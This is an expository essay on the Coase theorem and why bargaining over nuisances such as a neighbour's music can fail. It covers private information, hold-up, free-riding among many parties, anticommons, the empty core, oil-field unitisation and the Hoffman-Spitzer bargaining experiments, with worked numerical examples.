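The tax still leads to too little music, but the saving on lawyers is much larger than that loss. Even if the authority wasted all its revenue of 9, the total would be −4.5 instead of −18. The best tax in this example is 8 an hour, which leaves one hour of music and a total of 6.

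These figures depend on how fierce the contest is. MacKenzie and Ohndorf also try a milder version, in which spending more improves a side's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The two sides then spend half as much, and the totals are 0 without the tax and 9 with it, so the tax helps only if the authority uses the revenue.

Rosenkranz and Schmitz (2007), in *Can Coasean bargaining justify Pigouvian taxation?*, give another reason to combine a tax with bargaining. People may hold back from a useful investment before they bargain because the other side will capture part of the benefit, and a tax can reduce this problem. If the law already settles whether the musician may play, and neither side has such an investment to make, the tax only lowers the total from 18 to 13.5.

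## When do two neighbours fail to strike a good bargain?

Coase's result assumes that two people will agree whenever both can gain, and Medema's careful version adds the assumption that each knows what the other stands to gain or lose. Neighbours rarely know this, because the value of an evening's music to the musician and the harm it does next door are private information, known only to the person concerned. Both have reasons to keep it private. A musician who admits that playing matters a great deal, for example, can expect to be charged more for it.

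### One concert, two secrets

Suppose the neighbour has the right to quiet and may permit a single concert. The concert would be worth v to the musician and do the neighbour harm worth c. The two values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and each person knows only their own. The concert should go ahead whenever v is greater than c, which is half the time. If it always did, the average gain would be 1/6, counting cases with no concert as zero.

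In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple bargaining rule in which both people write down a price at the same time. If the musician's offer is at least as high as the neighbour's asking price, the concert goes ahead and the musician pays the neighbour the amount halfway between the two. Otherwise there is no concert.

Under this rule, neither side does best by being honest. A musician who offers slightly less than v loses only the deals that would have been priced at almost exactly v, which were worth almost nothing, and pays less on every other deal. The neighbour has the same reason to ask for more than c.

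The balance between a better price and a lost deal determines how far each goes. Suppose the neighbour asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, so that her price is equally likely to lie anywhere from 1/4 to 11/12. If the musician raises an offer b by a tiny amount, each extra deal brings in v − b. But the price rises by half that tiny amount on all the deals the musician would have won anyway, which are those with asking prices between 1/4 and b. The best offer therefore satisfies

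v − b = ½(b − ¼), which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12.

The same calculation from the neighbour's side gives back 2c/3 + 1/4, so neither can do better by changing alone. This is an equilibrium.

| Cost to neighbour | Value to musician | Asking price | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Concert, price 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.48 | Concert, price 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.48 | No concert, gain of 0.2 lost |

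The offer reaches the asking price only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. This happens with probability 9/32, or 28 per cent, whereas a concert is worthwhile 50 per cent of the time. Nearly half of the worthwhile concerts never happen, but these are the least valuable ones, with an average potential gain of 0.12, compared with 0.5 for those that do happen. The average gain over all cases is 9/64, about 84 per cent of the maximum possible.

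Other ways of bargaining do worse in this example. If the price is fixed at ½ and both neighbours can only accept or reject it, each answers honestly, but the concert takes place only when its cost is below ½ and its value is above ½.

| Procedure | Chance of a concert | Average gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know everything | 50% | 0.167 | 100% |
| Sealed offers | 28% | 0.141 | 84% |
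| Fixed price of ½ | 25% | 0.125 | 75% |
| Neighbour names a price, musician accepts or refuses | 25% | 0.125 | 75% |

The 84 per cent also depends on the two people finding the right equilibrium. If the neighbour always asks for 1 and the musician always offers 0, there is never a concert, and neither gains by changing their price alone.

### Why no procedure is perfect

It is natural to look for a cleverer rule, with more rounds or a mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that the search is hopeless under the following conditions:

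- Two people bargain over one indivisible thing.
- Their values are independent. Each can fall anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Payoffs are quasilinear, and neither person minds risk.
- Each can refuse to take part after learning their own value.
- No outsider adds money.

No bargaining procedure then has an equilibrium in which the two trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher than the seller's cost.

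Any equilibrium of any form of haggling can be reproduced by a mediator who asks both people in confidence for their true values and then plays their equilibrium strategies for them. Nobody gains by lying to the mediator, because that would amount to switching to a strategy that was no better in the original game. Economists call this the revelation principle. To cover every procedure, the proof therefore only has to show that no mediator can get honest answers, always reach the right decision and break even all at once.

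In the concert example, the argument takes four steps.

1. If the concert always goes ahead when it should, a musician with value v gets it with probability v, the chance that the neighbour's cost is lower.
2. This musician could pretend to have a slightly lower value and would then face the same payments as someone who really had it, while enjoying any concert slightly more. To make honesty worthwhile, the expected payoff must therefore rise with v at a rate equal to the chance of a concert. It cannot start below 0, because the musician may walk away. A musician with value v must then expect at least v²/2, and the average over all musicians is 1/6.
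3. By the same reasoning, a neighbour with cost c must expect at least (1 − c)²/2, and the average is again 1/6.
4. Together they must expect 1/3, but the concerts create only 1/6.

The missing 1/6 has to come from outside, and here it is as large as the whole gain from bargaining. In general, if F(t) is the chance that the cost is below t and G(t) the chance that the value is below t, the smallest subsidy that would do is

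∫ F(t)(1 − G(t)) dt,

taken over the part where the two ranges overlap. Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out the best that two people can do without a subsidy. For the concert, they should trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4, which is exactly what the sealed offers achieve. A more elaborate negotiation therefore cannot beat 84 per cent.

The proof depends on people being free to refuse to take part. An earlier procedure by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet always leads to the right decision without a subsidy, but some people who already know what the outcome is worth to them would do better to stay out. A landlord can use this procedure by making both tenants take part, which is not an option for two independent neighbours.

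Whether bargaining can be perfectly efficient also depends on how the possible costs and values are distributed. If the cost is never above ½ and the value never below it, a price of ½ always works. A fixed price can also work when the ranges overlap, if only a few values within them are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 leads to a sale exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. Spreading a little probability over the rest of the two ranges makes perfect efficiency impossible again, although a price of 2 would still be right nearly every time. The theorem therefore rules out perfect efficiency but does not imply that the loss is large.

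Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two people with private information can still trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if wealth has a large enough effect on what they want. Wealth effects can therefore support Coase's claim that bargaining is efficient, even though they can also make the outcome depend on who holds the right, as with the neighbour who spent extra wealth on quiet.

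### Whoever holds the right gets more of their way

Suppose instead that the musician has the right to play and the neighbour must pay to cancel the concert. With the same sealed offers, she succeeds only if her cost exceeds the musician's value by at least 1/4, so the concert goes ahead 72 per cent of the time. It went ahead 28 per cent of the time when she held the right, and the best figure is 50 per cent in both cases. With full information, the legal right would affect only who pays, but here it also largely determines whether the concert happens.

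In *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (2002), Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page proved that this bias is general, extending the theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite to divisible things such as hours of music. If payoffs are quasilinear and each further unit is worth less than the last, the outcome stays too close to the starting point on average, even in the most efficient equilibrium of any bargaining procedure. If payoffs are quadratic, as they are for the musician (12h − h²) and the neighbour (h²), this happens in every equilibrium. So if the two were unsure of each other's payoffs, they would tend to agree on too many hours when the musician held the right and too few when the neighbour did. Bargaining that cost 2 an hour had the same effect on the musician's hours, but uncertainty about payoffs has this effect even when bargaining costs nothing. In *An experimental study of the effect of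 private information* (2000), they also found the bias in the laboratory.

How much failed bargaining matters for the Coase theorem depends on how economists use the theorem. Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, observed that some treat it as a guide to how much governments should intervene, and others as a tautology, since people who negotiate efficiently will reach efficient outcomes. He argued that the theorem matters only if efficient negotiation is likely. He also asked whether it could be defended as a second-best claim, that private rights and bargaining do better than some reasonable alternative.

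Even that weaker claim can fail. Suppose the neighbour's cost still lies between 0 and 1, but the concert is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 to the musician. An official who knew only these ranges would permit every concert, for an average total of 0.5. If the neighbour may refuse, the best possible bargaining procedure yields about 0.47, because she sometimes holds out for a higher price than the musician will pay, and a concert worth more than its cost to her is lost. The comparison is unfair to bargaining in one respect, though, because if the law had given the right to the musician, the two would have started from 0.5 and could only have improved on it.

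### Paying people not to be a nuisance

Hidden values also make it easier to blackmail people in the way Cavers had warned Coase about. In 1964 the economist Stanislaw Wellisz remarked that Coase's analysis "opens up magnificent business prospects", because anyone sufficiently annoying could charge others for stopping. Medema traces the argument that followed, in which others pointed out that potential victims can make threats too. When polluters are liable, people might announce plans to move next to a factory to get paid for staying away.

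Suppose a tenant with no interest in drumming buys a drum kit for 5 and offers to stay quiet if the neighbour pays. Six hours of noise would do the neighbour 36 worth of harm, so she might pay 18. That payment is only a transfer, and the waste is the 5 spent on the kit. If she knew the tenant got nothing from drumming, she would refuse, because the tenant would then have little reason to go on. The scheme works because she cannot tell whether the tenant enjoys drumming.

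Medema is puzzled that when Coase wrote in 1960, he did not repeat his earlier concession about money wasted on threats. Coase's defenders replied that if transactions cost nothing, nobody needs to spend anything on a threat. Harold Demsetz added that competition between extortionists would drive the price of extortion down to zero. Demsetz's argument is weak for neighbours in a block of flats, because the one occupant on the other side of the wall has no competitors.

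### Investments made too early

Bargaining can fail because of choices made before it starts, even when both people know everything. Suppose the musician can take lessons before the two negotiate, and the lessons raise the value of h hours of playing from 12h − h² to 16h − h². The best amount of music rises from three hours to four and the total from 18 to 32, so the lessons are worth 14 to the pair. The two then bargain and split the gains from bargaining equally.

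| Musician's payoff | Neighbour holds the right | Musician holds the right |
|---|---|---|
| Without lessons | 9 | 45 |
| With lessons, before paying for them | 16 | 80 |
| Gain from lessons | 7 | 35 |

The lessons bring the pair 14, so they are worth taking at a price of 10. A musician who needs the neighbour's permission to play will not take them, because the neighbour gets half of the benefit in the later negotiation. Economists call this hold-up. If the musician has the right to play, the incentive to take lessons is too strong. The lessons increase what the neighbour must pay for quiet, so the musician would take them even at a price of 30. In both cases the later bargain is efficient, given the musician's earlier choice about lessons.

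An agreement made before the lessons would solve the problem, but people often don't yet know whom to talk to. Hovenkamp (2023) points out that a farmer has the widest choice before buying land and equipment, or even before deciding to farm, and that mistakes cost less to correct early. Coase's doctor learned of the noise only after building his consulting room, when moving the patients elsewhere meant abandoning the room.

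### Deadlock and broken promises

Two people who know exactly how much they could gain may still quarrel over how to divide it. Robert Cooter, a scholar of law and economics, argued in 1982 that the case for a "Hobbes theorem", in which people never agree on the split, was as strong as the case for the Coase theorem. Coase thought such quarrels unimportant, because he expected people to accept a reasonable division.

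A game the mathematician John Nash published in 1953 shows why rational neighbours can still fail to reach a deal. The musician and the neighbour can gain 18 from a deal. Each writes down a demand, and each gets what they demanded if the total is no more than 18. Otherwise both get nothing. Demands of 9 and 9 form an equilibrium, and so do 17 and 1. Both demanding all 18 is also an equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing their demand alone, so they never reach a deal. Coase and Cooter each described an equilibrium of this game.

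Two neighbours would be more likely to agree if one knew the other's demand before making their own. A neighbour who knew that the musician would insist on 12 would settle for 6. Easy communication does not replace this knowledge, and it may make agreement less likely because it also makes threats easier to send.

Agreeing on a price does little good if either side can ignore the agreement. Suppose the neighbour pays 18 each morning for a day with three hours of music instead of six. Once paid, the musician gains 9 by playing all six hours anyway. A neighbour who expects this will not pay, and the gain of 18 from the bargain is lost. Coase assumed that courts would enforce such contracts. Deryugina and colleagues find that in real disputes people are often unsure both who holds the right and whether a court will uphold it.

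Neighbours who deal with each other repeatedly can keep a bargain without a court to enforce it. The musician is 9 a day better off with the deal than without it, so breaking it gains 9 once and loses 9 on every later day. If both expect the deal to last, the musician keeps to three hours. A musician who is moving out tomorrow doesn't have this reason to keep the deal, and neither does one whose extra hours the neighbour cannot detect.

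### Is ignorance a transaction cost?

Defenders of the theorem answer these objections by counting private information as a transaction cost. Coase assumed transaction costs away, so on this view he never claimed that bargaining would work without full knowledge. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Eric Talley called private information "a particularly pernicious form of transaction cost". The economist Douglas Allen went further and held that transaction costs must be whatever costs stop the theorem from applying.

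Under Allen's definition, no counterexample can refute the theorem, because a failed bargain proves only that transaction costs were present. If transaction costs cover only meetings, paperwork and lawyers, the theorem can be false, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's result shows that it is. McKelvey and Page (1999), in *Taking the Coase Theorem Seriously*, describe this as a dilemma. A correct version of the theorem needs assumptions too strict for it to be much use for policy, and loosening them until they are plausible undermines the usual conclusions.

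Medema accepts the broad definition but denies that it makes the theorem empty. He argues that every theorem follows from its assumptions, and that this one is useful as a benchmark, describing ideal conditions against which to compare actual ones. This is a fair defence of the logic, but it gives up the practical claim that two neighbours with clear rights and time to talk can be expected to find the best outcome.

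It is also somewhat odd to class private information with the cost of lawyers. The neighbour can't simply pay to learn what the concert is worth, as she can pay to have a contract drawn up, because the only person who knows benefits from hiding it. In the example, the two lost 16 per cent of the gain even though the talks were free and the procedure was the best available.

### Sharing the right from the start

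In all these examples one person holds the whole right. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that bargaining can work perfectly when people share the right. Suppose that a coin toss decides who controls the evening unless the two agree otherwise. Quiet is worth c to the neighbour and the concert is worth v to the musician. As before, both values are private and between 0 and 1. Each person writes down a bid, and the higher bidder controls the evening and pays the other person half of the winning bid.

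In equilibrium, each neighbour bids two thirds of what the evening is worth to them, so it always goes to the one who values it more. A neighbour who values it at v expects v²/2 + 1/6 from the auction and v/2 from the coin toss. The auction is better by at least 1/24 for every v, so both are willing to take part. One neighbour pays the other, so no outside money is needed.

Segal and Whinston, in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, trace the difference to whether anyone could skip the negotiation without doing harm. If the neighbour holds the whole right, a musician who gets nothing from the concert can skip the negotiation, because silence is the right outcome anyway. So can a neighbour whose cost is 1. Segal and Whinston prove that efficient bargaining is impossible when both sides include such people and there is usually more than one way to divide the gains. Under the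 coin toss, anyone's absence risks a wrong decision, so everyone's participation creates gains to share. Each person may also turn out to be either the buyer or the seller, which weakens the motive to exaggerate in one direction.

The shares need not be equal. In this example, some procedure is perfect as long as each person's chance of controlling the evening if they fail to agree is between about 21 and 79 per cent. Outside those limits, the payments needed to keep both people honest again exceed the gains, and the shortfall grows to 1/6 when one person is certain to have control. The simple auction also relies on the two people's values having the same range. If the musician's values were usually higher, the two would shade their bids differently, and the person who valued the evening less would sometimes win.

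Neighbours could share control of a courtyard by taking alternate evenings and trading them. Courts usually give the whole right to one side, as they did with the doctor and the confectioner. In the concert example, a perfect bargain would need the largest subsidy when one side starts with the whole right.

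## What changes when many neighbours are affected?

Two neighbours can fail to agree because each hides what the music is worth to them, but larger groups can fail even when nobody hides anything. Suppose an organiser has the right to hold a late-night event in the courtyard of a block of flats, and will cancel it for 90. Ten neighbours would each gain 12 from the cancellation, 120 in all, so paying the organiser would leave them 30 better off together.

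### Who pays the organiser?

If all ten neighbours contribute, each pays 9 and gains 3. But if one neighbour paid nothing, the deal would still be worth making for the other nine, and that neighbour would get the same quiet night.

| Neighbours who join | Each member pays | Each member gains | Each outsider gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 3 | – |
| 9 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 8 | 11.25 | 0.75 | 12 |
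| 7 or fewer | – | 0 | 0 |

Anyone in a group of nine or ten does better by leaving. Nobody leaves a group of eight, because the remaining seven would gain only 84 between them and the event would go ahead. A group of eight is therefore an efficient equilibrium, though the two outsiders get 24 of the total gain of 30.

There are 45 possible groups of eight, and every neighbour would like to be outside all of them. If the ten had to answer in a fixed order, with everyone hearing each answer, the first two would refuse and the other eight would have to join. If they decide at the same time and nothing marks out who should pay, the natural equilibrium is for each to join with the same probability p. For nobody to prefer one choice to the other, the gain from being the decisive eighth member must balance the loss from joining when eight or nine others already have:

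36p⁷(1 − p)² × 0.75 = 9p⁸(1 − p) × 10 + p⁹ × 9.

This simplifies to 3(1 − p)² = 10p(1 − p) + p², so p is about 0.23. At least eight neighbours then join about once in 5,000 tries. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, since one person joining alone would change nothing.

In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (2000), the economists Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson argued that if agreement is voluntary, people must be free to stay away from the negotiation as well as to reject its terms. So in their simple model of a shared benefit, each person first decides alone whether to take part, and those who do then bargain without friction, as Coase supposed. Outcomes ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but Dixit and Olson concluded that the efficient ones do not survive even very small transaction costs.

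The table shows why small costs matter. The smallest group that can afford the deal has a surplus of less than one member's gain, because otherwise it could manage with one member fewer. Each member's share of that surplus shrinks as the group grows. Among the ten neighbours the share is 0.75, so none of them would attend an evening meeting that cost each of them 1. If a hundred neighbours each gained 1.2 from the cancellation, 76 would have to join before anybody gained, and each of the 76 would gain less than 0.02.

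The one-in-5,000 figure is probably too pessimistic for real people. In a laboratory version of this kind of game, Hong and Lim (2016, *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*) found that groups fell short of the efficient outcome, but by less than the theory predicts, particularly when there were more players. Letting people talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate.

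Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, mention two objections a defender of Coase could raise. One is that nobody can exclude the outsiders from the quiet, so property rights are incomplete and the theorem does not apply. The other is that the game has efficient equilibria, and it is unclear why intelligent players would miss them. To answer both, they built examples in which the owners can exclude outsiders and no equilibrium is efficient.

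In one example, two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a cheap one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. Together they should buy the good cable, which leaves each with 8 if they split the cost equally. But if one family refuses to discuss it until the other has bought a cable, and then pays half of what access is worth, the buyer does better with the cheap cable, which leaves 20 − 25 + 10 = 5, than with the good one, which leaves 24 − 32 + 12 = 4. The family that refused ends up with 10. This result depends heavily on whether a family can commit to not listening, and on whether it is barred from making its own offer in the meantime, which Ellingsen and Paltseva themselves call debatable.

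### Why two is different from three

In 2016 the same two economists published a general model of contracting. *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) sets out its steps. Players first decide whether to take part. Participants then propose contracts, which can promise any payments depending on what people later do. Each participant decides which contracts to sign, and a contract binds only if everybody who might pay or receive money under it has signed. Finally, all the players choose their actions. Everyone might refuse to sign simply because they expect others to refuse, so the model excludes equilibria in which the players could jointly agree on something better.

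With two players the outcome is efficient. If one stays out, the other has nobody to make a contract with, so there is no agreement to free-ride on. (The island families are an exception only because they can negotiate again after one has bought the cable.) With three or more, the rest can still make a contract, so a player may gain by staying out.

In an example Okada takes from the model, four people each have, say, 10 units of money, and each unit anyone spends on a shared benefit gives each of the four 0.4 units.

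| People in the agreement | Each member ends with | Each outsider ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 2 or fewer | 10 | 10 | 40 |

When all four take part, any one of them can leave and end with 22 instead of 16. The remaining three still contribute everything, because each 1 they spend returns 1.2 to them as a group. A second person would not leave, because the two remaining members would then get back only 0.8 for each 1 spent and would stop contributing. The agreement therefore settles at three members, with a total of 58. The best possible total is 64, so three members achieve three quarters of the gain that full participation would bring over no agreement. Deryugina and colleagues draw the same lesson from Ellingsen and Paltseva's work: bargains among many people miss the best outcome but can still do better than no bargain.

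They also note an exception: one polluter can make a separate, efficient deal with each victim if cutting pollution has no fixed cost, its cost and the harm both rise at a constant rate, and the polluter has no power over the price. One victim's deal then doesn't affect another's. The ten neighbours don't fit this case, because an event is cancelled either for all of them or for none.

Okada thinks the pessimism goes too far, because the three members and the outsider still have 6 to gain from bringing the outsider in. If they split it equally, the outsider ends with 23.5 and the others with 13.5 each. He proves that when talks can always resume and are very unlikely to break down, there is an equilibrium in which everybody joins at once and shares the gain. Under a further condition, every equilibrium of the type he studies ends in full participation. His results suit climate negotiations,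 to which he applies them, better than the courtyard, because the courtyard event has a date. A neighbour who misses the last meeting before it cannot be brought in later, so neighbours again gain by staying away.

### Promises that undo other promises

People can also commit money without signing an agreement. An employer who offers to match staff donations to charity needs only a reputation for paying, not anyone's consent. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, asked what happens when everyone can make binding promises of this kind before choosing what to do, with full information and no costs.

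Suppose each of two neighbours can plant a tree in the courtyard at a cost of 5. The first tree is worth 4 to each of them and the second 3. If both plant, each gains 7 − 5 = 2. If only one does, the planter loses 1 and the other gains 4, so neither plants. If each promises to pay the other 2 for planting, it is an equilibrium for both to plant. But one of them can do better by instead promising the other 1.10 for every tree in the courtyard, whoever plants it.

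| Payoffs (first neighbour, second neighbour) | Second plants | Second does not |
|---|---|---|
| First plants | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| First does not plant | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The first neighbour now prefers not to plant, whatever the second does, and the second sees this and plants alone. The first ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3. If the first neighbour planted, it would have to pay the second, which would cancel part of the reward the second had offered. This makes the first neighbour's refusal to plant believable.

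According to Jackson and Wilkie, efficiency between two people depends on how much each could get by being the only one to make promises. In this example each could get almost 3, but they cannot both get that from a total of 4. If both planting gave each of them 3, one planting alone gave the planter 0 and the other 4, and neither planting gave each of them 1, the same test would allow both to plant. The outcomes rank in the same order in both games, but a small change in the numbers decides whether free promises help.

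This particular problem gets easier with more people. With two neighbours, one's promise to plant or pay the other 100 has no force if the other can promise to pay the 100 back. With two others to pay 100 each, not planting costs 200, and neither of them can cancel that without paying more than they would receive. With three or more players, any outcome that leaves nobody worse off than in some equilibrium without promises can itself be an equilibrium. But so can the original one in which nobody plants, and the earlier problem returns if all the players but one can act together. Jackson and Wilkie suggest contracts that forbid any further contracts between the parties, and third parties who hold deposits.

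### When every owner can refuse

If the law instead lets each of the ten neighbours forbid the event, the organiser has to buy consent from all of them. Suppose the event is worth 150 to the organiser and still costs each neighbour 12, so it should go ahead. Once nine neighbours have accepted 12 each, the tenth can ask for anything up to 42. Every neighbour would therefore like to sign last, and the organiser would be foolish to pay the first nine before the tenth has signed. Making all the payments conditional on ten signatures removes the advantage of signing last, but each neighbour can still refuse.

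Legal scholars use the term anticommons for a resource that any one of its many owners can block others from using. Frank Michelman introduced the term in 1982, and Michael Heller made it popular. Schulz, Parisi and Depoorter, in *Fragmentation in Property*, give the example of two firms whose patents are both needed for one technology. The most that a user would pay for the pair is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. A single owner of both patents would charge ½. Two separate owners would each charge ⅓, so the pair would cost ⅔ and fewer users would buy it. The separate owners charge more in total because each ignores how raising its own price reduces the other's sales.

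With n owners, each charges 1/(n + 1), and the arithmetic soon becomes discouraging.

| Owners | Total price | Users who buy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 56% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 17% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9% | 17% |

The total price is n/(n + 1), the same fraction that gave the number of animals on the common pasture. Separate owners keep too many users off the technology, just as separate herders put too many animals on the grass.

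Ten owners together also earn only a third of what one owner would, so they would gain by jointly setting a single price, which would earn each of them 0.025. But if nine agree on a price and the tenth sets its own, the tenth earns 0.111 and the nine earn about 0.012 each, so every owner would rather stay out while the others pool their rights.

### Organising first

Groups still bargain, usually after somebody has organised them. Slaev (2017), in *Coasean versus Pigovian solutions to the problem of social cost*, points out that Coase analysed his legal cases as disputes between one source and one victim, even where the source was an airport or a railway terminal that troubled a whole district. A single landowner sued because it was too costly for the others to act together. People who share a right have to agree on what they want before they can trade it, and then collect money from members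 to pay for a deal or divide what they receive. Slaev regards these charges and payments as small Pigouvian taxes and subsidies, so a bargain between groups depends on the kind of authority Coase hoped to avoid.

A residents' association with the power to charge every flat 9 would get the event cancelled, and each household would gain 3. Dixit and Olson likewise ended by outlining a form of coercion that restores efficiency. But the association has to know who benefits. If three of the ten households would sleep through the event, cancelling it is worth only 84 in total, less than the 90 the building would pay. A vote would still pass it by seven to three, because each of the seven would gain 3.

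### Agreements that never settle

A group may find no stable agreement even when everyone affected takes part in the bargaining and nobody free rides. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen described two factories, A and B, whose smoke damages a laundry, C. The firms can earn the following amounts, in thousands of dollars, alone or by agreement.

| Firms in the agreement | Joint profit |
|---|---|
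| A alone | 3 |
| B alone | 8 |
| C alone | 24 |
| A and B | 15 |
| A and C | 31 |
| B and C | 36 |
| All three | 40 |

The best outcome is for both factories to close, which leaves the laundry with 40. If the factories are liable for the smoke, they close without any bargaining, because A operating alone would earn 3 and do 4 of damage, and B operating alone would earn 8 and do 9. If they are not liable, the laundry has to pay them to close, and however the three divide the 40, some of them could do better by breaking away to make a different deal.

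Suppose the three firms split their total of 40 into 5 for A, 10 for B and 25 for C. A and C can break away and take 5.5 and 25.5, leaving B with 8. B can then offer C a deal that gives B 9.5 and C 26.5, leaving A with 3. A and B can now combine for 4 and 11, leaving C with 24. These amounts total only 39, so all three gain by returning to a full agreement, and the cycle begins again. No division of the 40 prevents this. To keep every pair from leaving, A and B must together get at least 15, A and C at least 31, and B and C at least 36. These minimums add up to 82 and count each firm twice, so the three firms would need at least 41.

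The core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by leaving, and in this example it is empty. *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem* (Vind, 1992) reports that Aivazian and Callen concluded that the Coase theorem cannot be proved in such a case. Coase replied in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* that studying the example had not changed his views. Ellingsen and Paltseva side with him on the logic. When the core is empty, core theory makes no prediction, so it does not predict that the firms will fail to agree. Firms that noticed that their agreements kept breaking down could sign a contract with a penalty for leaving.

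The example also depends on its particular numbers. The factories earn 11 separately and 15 together, so they can gain from combining as well as from the laundry's money. If they gained 2 or less from combining, instead of 4, some division of the 40 would be stable. The case therefore involves a second relationship between the firms besides the smoke, and it is hard to say how often real disputes have this structure.

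Transaction costs can make an agreement among all three firms easier or harder to sustain. If any agreement costs 2 to conclude, however many firms sign it, the pairs can reach only 13, 29 and 34, and the three together 38. The division 4, 9 and 25 is then stable. If the cost rises steeply with the number of firms signing, an agreement among all three becomes harder to sustain.

### Oil fields

The best-known evidence on how the number of parties matters comes from American oil fields. Oil moves underground towards whichever well is pumping, so firms that share a field have the same problem as the herders. Each drills too many wells and pumps too fast, which wastes money and leaves oil in the ground. The firms would earn more in total under a single plan for the whole field.

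Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins studied attempts to agree on such plans. Deryugina and colleagues summarise what they found in a 1984 article:

- Four or five companies could negotiate an agreement.
- Ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to intervene.
- More than twelve could not agree on anything.

Libecap and Wiggins explained the last result by the influence of the oil companies, which was enough to block state intervention. These firms had lawyers and a great deal of money at stake, yet they stopped being able to reach agreement by themselves at about the number of households on one staircase. In a 1985 article, Wiggins and Libecap found that firms' unequal information also hindered private contracts, and a field with more firms has more such differences to settle. The figures come from one industry, and neighbours with similar flats might do somewhat better or worse.

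### Bargaining by software

In 2025 several writers proposed using artificial intelligence to lower these barriers. Séb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes how AI agents could negotiate over spillovers for the people they represent, making bargains among thousands practical. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Peyman Shahidi and colleagues, predicts that such agents will make searching, communicating and contracting much cheaper, but will also create problems such as congestion, because sending one more offer would cost almost nothing.

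Lower negotiation costs would remove one obstacle to cancelling the event. A meeting that costs each household 1 prevents the deal among eight neighbours, but exchanging messages at a cost of 0.01 does not. Agents could also keep talks open day and night, which is close to the condition under which Okada's players all eventually join the agreement.

The other obstacles do not depend on the cost of bargaining. The one-in-5,000 result assumed that joining was free. An agent that serves its household well will stay out of the group if the others are likely to pay, hold out for a high price if its consent is needed, and have the same reasons as the household to hide how much quiet is worth to it. In the example of the laundry and the factories, lower bargaining costs might even do harm, because a cost of 2 for each agreement produced a stable division and a cost of zero produced none.

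Software may be better than people at making commitments. An agent could promise to pay 9 only if the nine other households do the same, so that a single refusal would end the deal. But another household's agent could first commit to paying nothing, and the remaining nine would still gain 2 each by buying the organiser out without that household's help. To prevent this, the lease would have to require every household to take part.

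## Do people reach efficient bargains in experiments?

Experimenters set the payoffs for every outcome, so they know which outcome is efficient and can measure how often people reach it. The economist Elizabeth Hoffman and the law professor Matthew Spitzer ran the first well-known test of the Coase theorem in 1982. They put two students in a room with a list of numbers, and each number paid the two students different sums. The legal scholar McAdams (1998) reprints one list in a review of this research.

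| Number | A receives | B receives | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $12 | $12 |
| 1 | $4 | $10 | $14 |
| 2 | $6 | $6 | $12 |
| 3 | $8 | $4 | $12 |
| 4 | $9 | $2 | $11 |
| 5 | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| 6 | $11 | $0 | $11 |

A coin toss made one student the "controller", who could choose a number without the other's consent, just as a musician with the right to play can choose the hours. The other student could try to persuade the controller or offer money. The experimenters paid out the cash according to any written agreement, so neither student had to trust the other.

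Without a bargain, A would pick number 6 and B would pick number 0. Number 1 gives the largest combined payoff. If A is the controller, moving from 6 to 1 costs A $7 and earns B an extra $10, so any payment between those sums benefits both. If B is the controller, moving from 0 to 1 costs B $2 and earns A an extra $4. Under Coase's argument, the pair should therefore choose number 1 whoever wins the toss.

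Hoffman and Spitzer also tested groups of three. In some of these groups, two people shared control, and the lower of their two numbers took effect. McAdams gives the results for the main versions.

| Group | Payoffs each person saw | Groups that chose the best number |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Everyone's | 23 of 24 |
| Two people | Only their own | 19 of 20 |
| Three people | Everyone's | 27 of 29 |
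| Three people, one controller | Only their own | 19 of 21 |
| Three people, two controllers | Only their own | 9 of 15 |

In the experiment, 89.5 per cent of 114 decisions were efficient. Deryugina and colleagues report this figure for groups with full information and one controller, but the 114 decisions come from all versions, and the pairs with full information did better.

### Why did the controllers share?

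More than half of the 114 bargains ended within a dollar of an even split. In the list above, if controller A agrees to number 1 and an even split, A takes home $7, which is $4 less than A could have had by picking number 6 and ignoring B. Coase's bargainers would never accept less than they could get without a deal. Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee objected in 1985 that such results might show generosity instead of bargaining, since two people who like fairness would also choose the number with the most to share.

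Hoffman and Spitzer suspected that students who win control by a coin toss may feel no right to use it. In a 1985 experiment, they picked some controllers by coin toss and others by a simple game, and told some in each group that they had "earned" control. Without that remark, 61 per cent of bargains were nearly even splits, whether a coin or a game had picked the controller. With it, the share was 50 per cent after a coin toss and 32 per cent after a game. Over 90 per cent of the agreements were still efficient.

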